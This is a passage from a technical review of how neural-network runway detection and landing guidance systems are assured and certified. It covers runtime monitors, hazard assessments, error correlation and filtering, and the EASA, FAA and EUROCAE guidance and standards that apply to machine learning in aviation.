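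ASTM F3269-17, a standard for drones, allows a complex function with little assurance, provided that a trusted monitor can hand control to a trusted backup. EASA does not recognize the standard as an acceptable means of compliance. Cima and colleagues accept that the arrangement can work, and cite an experimental taxiing system that can simply stop the aircraft. But stopping on a runway may itself be dangerous, and recognizing danger may take a monitor as complex as the network. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, not make them less frequent. If the monitor has to be as complex as the network, they argue, developers would probably get a more reliable system by improving the network instead.

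Their own approach is to treat the monitor as part of the learned system and analyse it with the same statistics. The network, filter and monitor together then need a high assurance level, and adding an outside safety monitor cannot lower that requirement. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the monitoring function level C for pilot assistance and level A for full autonomy, the same levels as the guidance function. Data for testing a monitor are also easier to collect, because nobody has to mark the runway in each image.

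This answer works for false alarms but less well for missed warnings. A developer can sample the operating space and count how many good images the monitor rejects. But no sample can represent everything outside that space, so developers still have to anticipate what might go wrong. For example, a detection rate measured on images of roads and rivers is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect ice on the lens.

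Using several kinds of monitor reduces the risk that they all fail together. Conventional software can check the operating limits and image measures, so developers can assure those checks under DO-178C, but the checks catch only fairly obvious problems. For autonomous landing, Balduzzi and colleagues also call for an independent check based on other sensors. Satellite navigation could provide one, but not during outages when the camera is supposed to replace it.

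### Checking the output against the runway's shape

The known dimensions of a runway offer another independent check. To make this check, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can detect a faulty signal because the measurements are no longer consistent with one position. An Airbus company funded the work, and its first author, Romeo Valentin, also co-wrote the FAA report.

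Their network predicts the image coordinates of the runway's four corners, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. Software finds the pose that best fits all eight coordinates and calculates where the corners should appear from there. The differences between the predicted and calculated coordinates are called residuals. After correcting them for the effect of fitting the pose, the software computes

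*T* = Σ (*rᵢ* / *σᵢ*)²,

where *rᵢ* is a residual and *σᵢ* its predicted standard deviation. The monitor rejects the output if *T* is too large. A pose has six components, so eight coordinates leave two to spare. If the errors are independent and as large as predicted, *T* exceeds a value *t* with probability e^(−*t*/2). A threshold of 9.2 would therefore reject 1% of good outputs.

Daedalean's extractor could not use this check in its current form. It outputs six numbers for a pose with six components, so some pose always fits them exactly and the residuals are zero. Adding the position of the runway's far end, and taking the runway's length from the database, would provide one more number than the pose requires.

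Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from LARD, the public landing dataset. They tried three standard network designs, whose average errors ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, and used the simplest for the remaining tests. Its predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and they estimate that increasing them by about 20% would correct this. Without the correction, *T* would be about 1.44 times too large, and the 9.2 threshold would reject about 4% of good outputs instead of 1%.

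To test the monitor, they took an error the network had made on one image, where it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and introduced it into the predictions for all the validation images. The values of *T* were then clearly separated from the normal ones. They give no detection rate and tested only this type of error. The check gets weaker as the errors in the corners become more closely related, because another pose may then fit all four wrong corners. They also describe splitting the images at random, so the network may have trained on the runways in the validation images. They call for further tests on real images.

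### Monitoring the network's internal features

In a successor to this work, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) examined the inside of a network they had trained, which divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch as 384 numbers. An algorithm then expressed each patch's numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a set of 512. Some patterns correspond to content, such as runway edges, and others to style, such as haze or colouring. The researchers classified a pattern as content if its activity was similar across all four image sources (two simulators and two satellite sources). The network's final stage, which computes the corners, relied almost entirely on content patterns.

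The out-of-model-scope monitor checks whether the network has found enough relevant patterns in an image, and rejects the output if not. It uses only 34 of the 512 patterns, 78% of them content, so a person could inspect each one. On an artificial test set, it achieved an area under the curve of 0.96, meaning it would rank a random good image above a random bad one 96% of the time. But the monitor must rarely interrupt guidance, and if the scores of both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that rejected 1% of good images would catch only about 56% of bad ones. The test images were also derived from simulators and satellite pictures, not from a camera on an approaching aircraft.

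## From image errors to aircraft hazards

A wrong estimate from one image endangers an aircraft only if it passes through the rest of the software and changes what the pilot or autopilot does. To find out when that happens, engineers trace possible failures of the whole system back to their causes and follow the network's errors through to the guidance.

### Failure conditions and their severity

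In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list a system's functions, work out how each could fail, and grade the effect on the aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues divide the landing system into three functions: detecting a runway, providing guidance to it, and monitoring the system. They identify ten failure conditions for pilot assistance and eight for full autonomy, which they include only as an example.

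| Failure | Pilot assistance | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of runway detection, announced | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of runway detection, unannounced | Minor | Minor |
| Detection of something that is not a runway | Minor | Not listed |
| Failure to detect a runway in view | Minor | Not listed |
| Loss of guidance, announced | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of guidance, unannounced | Minor | Hazardous |
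| Wrong guidance, announced | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, unannounced | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of monitoring | Major | Catastrophic |
| False alarms from monitoring | Minor | Minor |

An announced loss of guidance does little harm when a pilot is flying in daylight and clear weather, because the pilot can land by eye. Even if the loss is unannounced, the pilot will soon notice it on the display. Wrong guidance is worse because it looks like correct guidance, so the pilot may follow it before noticing that it disagrees with the view outside. In an autonomous aircraft, no pilot is checking the guidance against the view outside, and the autopilot could follow wrong guidance and fly a fully working aircraft into the ground.

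These grades depend heavily on the task, as a comparison with traffic detection shows. If a traffic detector fails without warning, the display shows no traffic, just as it would if the sky were empty. Cima and colleagues grade this failure as major for pilot assistance, and as hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course.

Both assessments rely heavily on the pilot. Cima and colleagues assume that pilots stay as alert to other aircraft as they would be without the system. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the pilot to notice wrong landing guidance and correct the approach, so they grade this failure as major and no higher. Neither project tested these assumptions with pilots, and a pilot may check the guidance less carefully after it has been good on a hundred landings.

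For autonomy, the minor grades also depend on the assumption that the aircraft has another way to land. That may be false during a satellite navigation outage, when the camera system is supposed to be the backup. Announced loss would then be much more serious than its grade in the table.

### The two fault trees

A fault tree starts from one failure condition and branches into the events that could cause it. The probabilities of two events roughly add if either is enough to cause the failure, and multiply if both must happen together and the events are independent. Balduzzi and colleagues drew trees for only two of the 18 conditions, both of which had occurred in the Florida flights. The public version of CoDANN II has no fault trees for traffic detection because the partners removed them as confidential.

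The first tree covers unannounced loss of guidance, which occurs when guidance is lost and the function that should announce the loss also fails. Guidance could be lost if the camera's light sensor fails, the software fails to prepare the image, or the system fails to track the runway. Tracking could fail if the network misses the runway in several consecutive images or the detector loses a runway it was already following. In Florida, the system lost the runway during sharp turns, and the function for announcing the loss did not exist yet.

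The second tree is for unannounced wrong guidance, which again requires a failure of the announcing function. Its other branches include these causes:

- The system locks on to the wrong runway or on to something that is not a runway.
- The crew selects the wrong runway.
- The database contains the wrong runway dimensions.
- The system extrapolates the aircraft's pose from old measurements because it has no new ones.

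Learning assurance could not have prevented the wrong database width at Vero Beach, for example, because the network worked correctly.

The second tree has no separate branch for a wrong estimate by the runway extractor, even though the FAA project concentrated on that network. Such an error would presumably fall under a general entry for incorrect quantities derived from a track. Neither tree contains probabilities, so the error bounds calculated for the network are never linked to the failure conditions they were meant to support.

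### Assurance levels and what architecture can change

From the severities, Balduzzi and colleagues allocate a design assurance level to each function:

| Function | Pilot assistance | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection | D | D |
| Landing guidance | C | A |
| Monitoring | C | A |

Level D for runway detection is hard to reconcile with the second fault tree, in which locking on to the wrong runway leads to wrong guidance. For pilot assistance, the developer could argue that the pilot confirms the runway on the display first. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to make this check, and the hazard table for autonomy omits false detections. Unless another system confirms the runway, a detection error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, and level D would be too low.

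ARP4754A allows a component to have a lower assurance level when a failure condition occurs only if two independent functions both fail. For a catastrophic condition, the developer can assign level A to one function and a level as low as C to the other, or level B to both. In principle, a thoroughly assured cross-check could therefore reduce the level required of the neural network. Balduzzi and colleagues call for an independent cross-check in the autonomous case, but they still assign level A to the guidance function.

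This agrees with CoDANN II, in which Cima and colleagues argue that supervision by a simple safety system does not justify a lower level for the network, tracker and monitor. They doubt that such a supervisor can usually be simple, and they point out that switching to a backup can itself introduce unexpected behaviour. They cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where they argue that this kind of architecture failed during maintenance and safety testing. But they leave open whether future work might find a way to give credit for a supervisor.

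Their objections apply less to pilot assistance, where the backup is to blank the display and let the pilot land by eye, which is simple and safe in clear weather. An autonomous aircraft could abandon the approach and climb away, but it would still need another way to land.

Cima and colleagues prefer to keep the learned part as small as possible. In both of Daedalean's systems, the networks process single images, and conventional software handles everything that depends on time. This leaves less for learning assurance to cover, but the learned part still needs the full level of assurance.

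Duplicating equipment helps only against failures that the copies do not share. Paul and colleagues studied a hypothetical runway alignment system that has cameras on the nose and on each wing, and they assumed it to be level A. Three cameras protect against a dirty lens or a broken cable, but if identical networks processed the three views, fog or an unfamiliar runway marking could mislead all of them at once. Paul and colleagues therefore assess failures at several levels, from the whole system down to the network.

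### From image geometry to position

Whether an error in the runway extractor's output matters depends on where the aircraft is. The height calculation is the clearest case. For a level camera on the extended centreline, a small error Δ*θ* in the angle between the runway's sidelines changes the computed height by about

Δ*h* = (*h*²/*w* + *w*/4) Δ*θ*,

where *h* is the true height, *w* is the runway's width and Δ*θ* is in radians. The square of the height dominates except very close to the ground. For a 30-metre runway, an error of a tenth of a degree has these effects:

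| Distance to the threshold | Height error on a 3° approach | Height error on an 8° approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 nautical miles | 0.06 m | 0.4 m |
| 1 km | 0.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 3 km | 1.5 m | 10 m |
| 2 nautical miles | 2.2 m | 16 m |

The extractor's median error on new approaches to Valkaria was 0.4°, four times the error in the table. At the far end of the operating range, that would mean a height error of about 9 metres on a 3° approach and more than 60 metres on an 8° approach.

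An error in the sideline angle, however, has little effect on the glide slope. The computed distance is proportional to the computed height, so both are wrong by the same percentage and the angle down to the runway stays the same. That angle depends mainly on how far the threshold lies below the vanishing point in the image. A consistent vertical error in the vanishing point is therefore more dangerous for an aircraft following the glide slope, even if the computed height looks reasonable. One runway was left out of the statistical guarantees because of such an error.

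Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the sensitivity of four outputs (distance, height, glide slope and sideways deviation) to each of the six numbers from the network. They did this for many positions and found the outputs robust, with four exceptions:

| Output | Sensitive to errors in | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Angle between the sidelines | Medium distances, far to one side |
| Distance | Bisector angle | Medium distances, low heights |
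| Height | Angle between the sidelines | Large distances and heights |
| Sideways deviation | Angle between the sidelines | Far to one side |

As the geometry would suggest, none of the exceptions concerns the glide slope. But the analysis does not define "robust" numerically, so an engineer could not use it to set a limit on the network's errors. It also covers positions only out to 3 kilometres, while the operating range extends to 3.7, so it leaves out the most distant positions, where the computed height is most sensitive. The aircraft in the analysis always points along the runway, although the limits permit it to point up to 30° away.

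### Filtering the estimates

The pose filter reduces these errors by combining each new estimate with a prediction of where the aircraft should be. For a single quantity such as height, a Kalman filter calculates

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction),

with *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 3 metres and the measurement one of 6. *K* is then 0.2, and a measurement 20 metres above the prediction raises the estimate by only 4 metres. If the network were overconfident and gave a standard deviation of 3 metres for the same measurement, *K* would be 0.5 and the estimate would rise by 10 metres.

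To find out how well this works, Balduzzi and colleagues simulated approaches without using images. They calculated the correct six numbers at each moment, added random errors, converted the results into poses, and compared these with the true poses. This links the network's error statistics to the guidance, and any number of approaches can be simulated without further flights or labelling.

They used two approaches that start 3 kilometres from the runway. One is straight, with a 3° glide slope. The other swings about 200 metres to the side twice, with a glide slope that varies between 4.5° and 5.5°. They ran each approach 20 times with three kinds of processing:

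| Processing | Result |
|---|---|
| No filter | Correct on average but noisy, with very large errors in height and sideways deviation on the curved approach |
| Moving average over two seconds | Less noise, but some outliers in glide slope, height and distance on the curved approach |
| Kalman filter | Much less noise, with no large outliers on either approach |

The comparison supports the choice of a Kalman filter, but it is weak evidence of safety. Even if none of 20 runs produces a large outlier, up to 14% of all runs could still have one, at 95% confidence. Balduzzi and colleagues give the results only as plots and acknowledge that a complete analysis would use a very large number of approaches. It would also check that the filter's estimated uncertainty covers its errors, which they did not show.

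The simulated errors are also optimistic, because they are based on the hypothetical guarantees for a million test images. Those guarantees apply to normalized errors, and Balduzzi and colleagues do not explain how they converted those errors back into pixels and degrees.

The filter's design also assumes that the network's errors average zero. Balduzzi and colleagues consider this valid, but for four of the six numbers, their guaranteed range for the mean error excludes zero. Cima and colleagues warn that a bound on the average size of errors does not rule out systematic ones. They say developers should correct the training data or find the conditions in which systematic errors occur. No filter that uses only the camera can distinguish a constant height error from an aircraft that really is higher.

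### Errors that last for several images

The filter also treats the error in each image as independent of the one before. Balduzzi and colleagues checked this by measuring how long errors persist. If *ρ*(*t*) is the correlation between errors *t* images apart, the integrated autocorrelation time is

*τ* = 1 + 2 Σ *ρ*(*t*),

counted in images. It is 1 for independent errors and grows as errors last longer. They calculated it from the average correlations over all real training approaches, and separately for one approach at Valkaria and one at Buochs. The table gives the results in seconds.

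| Number describing the runway | All training approaches | Valkaria | Buochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 3.09 | 0.56 | 2.43 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 3.52 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Inclination angle | 3.36 | 1.56 | 6.00 |
| Angle between the sidelines | 3.00 | 1.26 | 0.60 |
| Bisector angle | 2.72 | 1.57 | 2.54 |
| Distance to the threshold | Not given | 1.28 | 2.00 |

Three seconds is 18 images, and it understates how long errors last because the calculation first subtracts the average error of each approach. If a network placed a runway half a degree too high throughout a 90-second approach, the subtraction would remove the entire error. The main figures also come from approaches the network had trained on, so they do not measure how long errors last at a new runway.

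The filter gives less protection when errors persist from one image to the next. Suppose 1% of images produce a dangerously wrong estimate, and the filter prevents harm unless three consecutive images are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that any given three consecutive images are all wrong is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the errors are fully correlated, one wrong image means the next two are also wrong, and the chance stays at 1%.

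The measured correlation is much closer to the second case. Suppose large errors persisted as ordinary errors did, with a correlation that faded steadily over an autocorrelation time of 18 images. A wrong image would then be followed by another about 90% of the time, and the chance of three in a row would be about 0.8%, which is 8,000 times the chance if errors were independent. Large errors may not persist in the same way, but nobody has published measurements of them for this system.

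The same assumption overstates the benefit of averaging. The camera takes 12 images in two seconds. Averaging 12 independent errors would reduce their standard deviation by 71%, but with the correlation just described the reduction is only about 18%. A filter designed for independent errors would therefore calculate an uncertainty nearly three times too small, which would also weaken any monitor that uses this uncertainty to decide when to withhold guidance.

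Cima and colleagues note that filtering works well against isolated glitches but not where the network is weak across a whole region of the operating space. A developer can therefore claim that filtering turns a 1% error rate into one in a million only for isolated glitches, and has to show that most of the dangerous errors are of that kind. When errors persist, the rate per approach can equal or exceed the rate per image, because a single approach may pass through several difficult conditions.

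Filters designed for correlated errors would report a more realistic uncertainty, but to reduce the errors themselves, the system needs information from sources with different weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues kept inertial measurements out of the pose filter so that the guidance would depend only on images. This makes the camera a more independent backup for satellite navigation, but it excludes a sensor that fog and glare cannot affect.

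### Finding a runway and keeping track of it

The tracker that follows runways from image to image relies on the same kind of argument. Balduzzi and colleagues derive its performance from the network's error rates by assuming that the images are independent of one another, but they say that a complete assessment would include correlation between images.

The projects' analysis of false detections covers random ones that happen to line up in successive images. If the network makes a false detection in a fraction *p* of images, the chance that *n* in a row fall within the same small fraction *A* of the picture is at most about (*Ap*)ⁿ. With *p* = 10%, *A* = 1% and *n* = 5, this bound is one in a million billion. But a road that resembles a runway stays in the same place, and the network may mistake it for a runway in every image. All the false detections in Florida, including the river with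 two bridges, were systematic errors of this sort, so the formula did not apply to them.

The system misses a runway if it never gets enough consecutive detections. Suppose the network overlooks a visible runway in 10% of images and the tracker needs five detections in a row. The chance of missing the runway for 50 images, or about eight seconds, is then roughly one in a million. Balduzzi and colleagues find that this probability falls quickly as the period increases from 8 to 33 seconds. Waiting for five detections also delays the guidance by an average of 5.84 images, or just under a second, if the network overlooks the runway in 5% of images.

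Once the system is tracking a runway, the time between interruptions depends strongly on how many misses the tracker tolerates. The table again assumes that the network misses the runway in 10% of images. The probabilities are from Balduzzi and colleagues, and the average times follow from the same assumptions.

| Consecutive misses before the tracker drops the runway | Chance of an interruption in five minutes | Average time between interruptions |
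|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | 5 hours |
| 10 | 1.6 in 10 million | 59 years |

Letting the tracker miss five more images in a row before it loses the runway appears to improve reliability by a factor of 100,000. But if the detector's misses persisted as the extractor's errors do, a tracker that tolerated ten misses would lose the runway about seven times in five minutes. Nobody has measured how long the detector's misses last, so the true figure could be anywhere between these two estimates. The system briefly lost the runway on two approaches during the first Florida flight, but its computer was slow, so this is a poor test of either calculation.

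While the tracker waits for a tenth miss, the system extrapolates the pose for 1.7 seconds, during which a light aircraft flies about 60 metres. Extrapolation is one of the causes of wrong guidance in the second fault tree, so making the tracker wait for more misses can prevent minor failures but make a major one more likely.

### Whether the numbers would meet the targets

Balduzzi and colleagues demonstrate most of the methods for a safety assessment, but their results do not yield a failure rate for the aircraft. They write that their analysis, though limited in scope, provides "all the elements for a complete safety assessment". They list quantities that need target values, such as false detections per flight hour and the accuracy of the pose at each stage of the approach, but give no values.

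The failure limits in general aviation rules are a rough standard for comparison. For large aircraft, regulators usually allow a major failure condition once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one once in a billion. For the lightest single-engined piston aeroplanes, FAA guidance allows a major one once in 10,000 hours and a catastrophic one once in a million. The calculations below use these more lenient limits and assume one landing per flight hour.

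For pilot assistance, the system could then give wrong guidance without warning on at most 1 landing in 10,000. If a monitor independently caught 99% of wrong guidance, the rest of the system could give wrong guidance on 1 landing in 100 and still meet this limit. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent approaches without a failure, which a company could fly. The 18 approaches in Florida fall far short of this, since the prototype failed to track the intended runway correctly on three of them and its monitor was switched off. The developer also could not reduce the calculated rate by assuming that pilots would catch most errors, because the major grade already depends on pilots catching them.

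The limit for losing guidance, a minor failure, is about once in 1,000 hours. With a tolerance of five misses, the model that treats misses as independent predicts an interruption on about 1 landing in 200, which would exceed the limit if every interruption counted as a loss. With a tolerance of ten, the system would meet the limit easily, but only if misses are close to independent.

For autonomous operation, the system could give wrong guidance without warning on no more than one landing in a million. A developer might try to meet this limit with guidance that is wrong on at most 1 landing in 1,000 and an independent cross-check that misses at most 1 error in 1,000. Demonstrating the first rate would take about 3,000 approaches without a failure. Demonstrating the second would take about 3,000 cases of wrong guidance, all caught by the cross-check, and a system that met its guidance target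 would need three million landings to produce them. The developer would therefore have to create the cases artificially and argue that they resemble the errors that occur in service. The landing project's data fall far short of supporting such a claim, and the limit for large aircraft, one occurrence in a billion flight hours, is a thousand times stricter.

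## How the studies entered EASA guidance and industry standards

Neither EASA nor the FAA treated the reports from the CoDANN studies and the FAA project as policy, so applicants could not use them to determine what evidence the authority would accept. EASA has since put many of the studies' ideas into its guidance and has started turning that guidance into rules.

EASA published its first AI roadmap in February 2020, a month before CoDANN I ended. The roadmap named learning assurance as one of four "building blocks" of trustworthy AI, along with explainability, an analysis of the application's trustworthiness, and measures to reduce the remaining safety risk. The studies supplied a sequence of steps for carrying out learning assurance, though they did not originate the idea. EASA later described the W-shaped process as an essential finding of the first report.

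In April 2021, EASA released draft guidance for Level 1 systems, which assist a person. The draft used findings from both projects, according to EASA's web page for the report by Cima and colleagues. CoDANN II, published a month later, took two of its step names from the draft. In a passage quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA proposed shifting assurance towards the data, the learning process and its verification. It saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample of data would perform adequately on unseen data.

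### The W-shaped steps in the concept papers

EASA published the revised guidance in December 2021 as Issue 01 of a "concept paper", a document that anticipates formal rules. Its chapter on learning assurance has 12 sections, nine of which correspond to steps of the W-shaped process.

| Step of the W-shaped process | Section of Issue 01 |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements and architecture management |
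| Data management | Data management |
| Learning process management | Learning process management |
| Model training | Training and learning process validation |
| Learning process verification | Learning process verification |
| Model implementation | Trained model implementation |
| Inference model verification and integration | Inference model verification |
| Independent data and learning verification | Data and learning verification |
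| Requirements verification | Verification of requirements allocated to the learned component |
| – | Learning assurance process planning |
| – | Configuration management |
| – | Quality and process assurance |

The last three sections cover activities that DO-178C also requires, so they make the W usable as a complete assurance process but add little about learning itself.

EASA sets numbered objectives for applicants, such as LM-04 on generalization bounds. Where practicable, it also describes "anticipated means of compliance", which are the methods it expects to accept for meeting an objective. EASA planned to complete these using discussions in certification projects and progress on industry standards. An applicant could therefore know what to demonstrate without knowing how. This was still a problem in 2026, when *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems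 in Aviation* described EASA's objectives as high-level, with limited guidance on meeting them.

Issue 01 also covers matters outside the W, including information security, ethics and the organisation that develops the system. The ethics objectives that Waller lists in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* cover the risk of de-skilling, which the W does not require a developer to examine. This risk matters for landings because the landing system's hazard assessment assumes that a pilot will notice wrong guidance, and a pilot who has lost practice at judging an approach by eye may be slower to do so. Some of the other ethical questions, such as those about personal data, have little bearing on a runway camera.

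Issue 02, published on 6 March 2024, also covers Level 2 systems. EASA expanded the section on learning assurance from about 22 pages to 38 and placed it under a broader heading, "AI assurance", with the explanations that developers and investigators need. Explanations for pilots and other users moved to a new chapter on human factors, about 35 pages long, which also covers teamwork between people and AI, interface design, and how users recover from errors. EASA also added the uncertainty of machine learning to its list of main challenges. The landing system's monitor depends on estimates of that uncertainty, and those estimates were badly wrong at new runways.

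Both issues state that they are not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Even before a general rule exists, EASA can refer to them in a product's certification project through a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency and the applicant will handle a question the existing rules do not cover.

### The landing system as a worked example

The landing system is the first worked example in both issues. It takes up about seven pages in Issue 01 and 14 in Issue 02, where the heading names Daedalean. EASA uses such examples to check that applicants can achieve its objectives, but says it has only partly applied the guidance to them. The example uses the earlier CoDANN design, which predicts the runway's corners instead of its lines, so the Florida flights are not direct evidence for this design.

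EASA classifies a system by how it shares work with people. The descriptions below follow a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. The landing examples are invented, except the one for Level 1.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example from landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Indexing recorded approaches for an archive |
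| 1 | Supports a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides | Showing a pilot the runway and the deviation from the glide slope |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight | Steering the approach while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Landing an aircraft with nobody at the controls |

AIN (2024) describes Daedalean's system as Level 1A. Level 1A covers systems that add to what a person perceives or understands, and Level 1B covers those that also help the person decide what to do. A display of the runway's position fits Level 1A, but a steering cue comes closer to suggesting an action, so an applicant would have to justify the classification for each function.

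EASA renamed the higher levels between the consultation draft of Issue 02 and the final version. Level 2 changed from "human-machine teaming" to "human-AI teaming", and Level 3 from "more autonomous machine" to "advanced automation". Older documents, including the FAA landing report, use the earlier scheme, so a level quoted from them may not match the current definitions exactly.

The AI level is separate from the design assurance level, which depends on how much harm a failure could do. For the landing system, the two rise together, because removing the pilot also removes the person who might catch an error. In other systems, a failure could be catastrophic even with a pilot supervising.

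### The landing project's evidence against three objectives

EASA's September 2026 paper includes questions for authorities to ask applicants, which makes it easier to compare the guidance with real evidence.

Authorities should ask how the applicant selected, labelled and protected the datasets, and whether they are representative. Daedalean could answer much of this from its archive and its label inspection procedure. It could not show that the images were representative, because nobody had estimated how often each condition would occur in service. An assessor could therefore reasonably reject the dataset even after accepting the data management procedure.

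A developer with a larger dataset might want to label it with an AI tool, because labelling a million images by hand would take a team several weeks. EASA says such a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Inspecting a small sample from each batch, as Daedalean did, would probably not count as full verification.

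Objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalization bounds. The landing project's method could meet this objective, but the published numbers could not, because they depend on a nonexistent test set and on assumptions that the data violated. An applicant could fix most of this by collecting a proper test set and recalculating. The large errors at new runways are a harder problem, because a correct bound might show that the network is not good enough.

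EASA wants applicants to explain how, once the system is in service, they will detect and manage unexpected behaviour, declining performance and data drift (gradual changes in the inputs, caused for example by new runway markings or an ageing camera). The landing project's monitor addresses only part of this, because the team reported tests on false detections but not on fog or a dirty lens.

Even a good monitor could miss gradual drift if it checks each image separately. If a lens slowly became cloudy, each image might stay just within the threshold while the average error grew. To detect this, the operator would need to record the uncertainty scores over months and compare them with those from development. Balduzzi and colleagues do not present such a plan. That is understandable for a prototype, but it would leave EASA's question unanswered.

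### Binding rules, guidance and drafts

EASA's first formal proposal on AI is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft published for comment on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses as of September.

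The proposal alone does not explain how the maker of a landing system can obtain a certificate. A second proposal has to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic control. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but it had not yet appeared when Ryan wrote. The work is extensive, since EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking list the regulations on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes among those affected, along with all related certification specifications.

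EASA is still extending the concept paper. In June 2026, it released a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds Level 3 systems and two more techniques: reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (working with explicit rules and knowledge). The landing networks learn from labelled images, so the material on these techniques does not apply to them. The Level 3 material would matter if the networks were used autonomously.

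The pressure for binding rules comes partly from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act affects aircraft mainly through aviation law. Its Article 108 amended the Basic Regulation, which governs civil aviation in the EU. When the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules concerning AI in safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to those requirements.

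In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation. The explanatory page *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the change as a technical correction that leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place. The new aviation paragraphs contain no deadline, whereas the regulation requires the Commission to adopt equivalent rules for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028.

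An applicant at the end of 2026 therefore has to deal with documents of very different standing:

| Document | Status | Effect on an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Regulation, as amended | Law in force | Governs certification, but the AI amendments direct the Commission and set no technical test for a network |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance | Shows what EASA is likely to expect, and EASA can refer to it in a project |
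| Concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft | Shows the direction of EASA's thinking on Level 3 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft | No legal force until EASA completes the rulemaking |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Voluntary, unless an authority or contract requires it |

### The industry standard

Aviation authorities usually leave detailed methods to industry standards and then recognize them as an acceptable way to comply, as they did with DO-178C. The planned equivalent for machine learning is ED-324, which will also be published as ARP6983. A joint committee of EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE International's G-34 has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE develops European aviation standards, and SAE International is the American organisation that publishes ARP4754A.

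The committee first published a report in 2021 on where existing standards fell short, then a common vocabulary in December 2024. EUROCAE opened a draft of the standard for comment in August 2025, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A companion report on use cases had been delayed from the second quarter of 2026 to mid-2027. Even if the committee publishes the standard on time, the first applicants will have to interpret it without its use cases.

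The title of ED-324 has also changed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced the draft as a "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". The current title refers to "Development and Assurance considerations" for systems that use machine learning. It is narrower because it leaves out other kinds of AI and no longer mentions certification approval. The change may also mean that the document is less prescriptive, though a title is weak evidence for that.

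The CoDANN studies' influence is harder to trace in this standard than in the concept papers, which name the studies. Waller's slides show both EASA's partnership projects and the joint committee as contributors to the agency's guidance. EASA expects the committee's work to help complete the agency's means of compliance. If EASA and the FAA recognize ED-324, an applicant could follow one detailed method for both authorities. Until then, each applicant has to agree on a method with the authority, using the concept paper as a starting point.

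### An alternative based on three properties

The FAA is also considering a different way to approve unconventional software. An applicant would not follow a fixed set of activities, but would argue that the product has three Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers defined is correct and complete, compared with what the aircraft and its users need.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the developers defined, under all foreseeable operating conditions.
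- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, applied these properties to neural networks in a July 2026 report for the FAA. They had previously tried the approach on a level D system, whose failure would have only minor effects. Their new example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown, and they assumed it to be level A.

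They chose the example from four candidates by a weighted score, which gave a weight of 9 to an existing AI implementation, 1 to safety criticality and 0 to existing verification evidence. This was sensible for a study of arguments, but it means the example was never meant to show that a level A network is ready for approval. The network is also tiny. It receives a simulator image reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels and has roughly 2,300 parameters, about a thousandth as many as each network in Daedalean's runway extractor.

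The safety assessment links failures of the aircraft, its camera subsystems and their neural networks. At the aircraft level, the dangerous outcomes are losing the steering function or steering wrongly, both of which are catastrophic. They can result from missing or misleading data from the camera subsystems. Within a subsystem, the network can give a wrong answer because an image is slightly distorted, or no answer because an input filter rejects the image as too unfamiliar.

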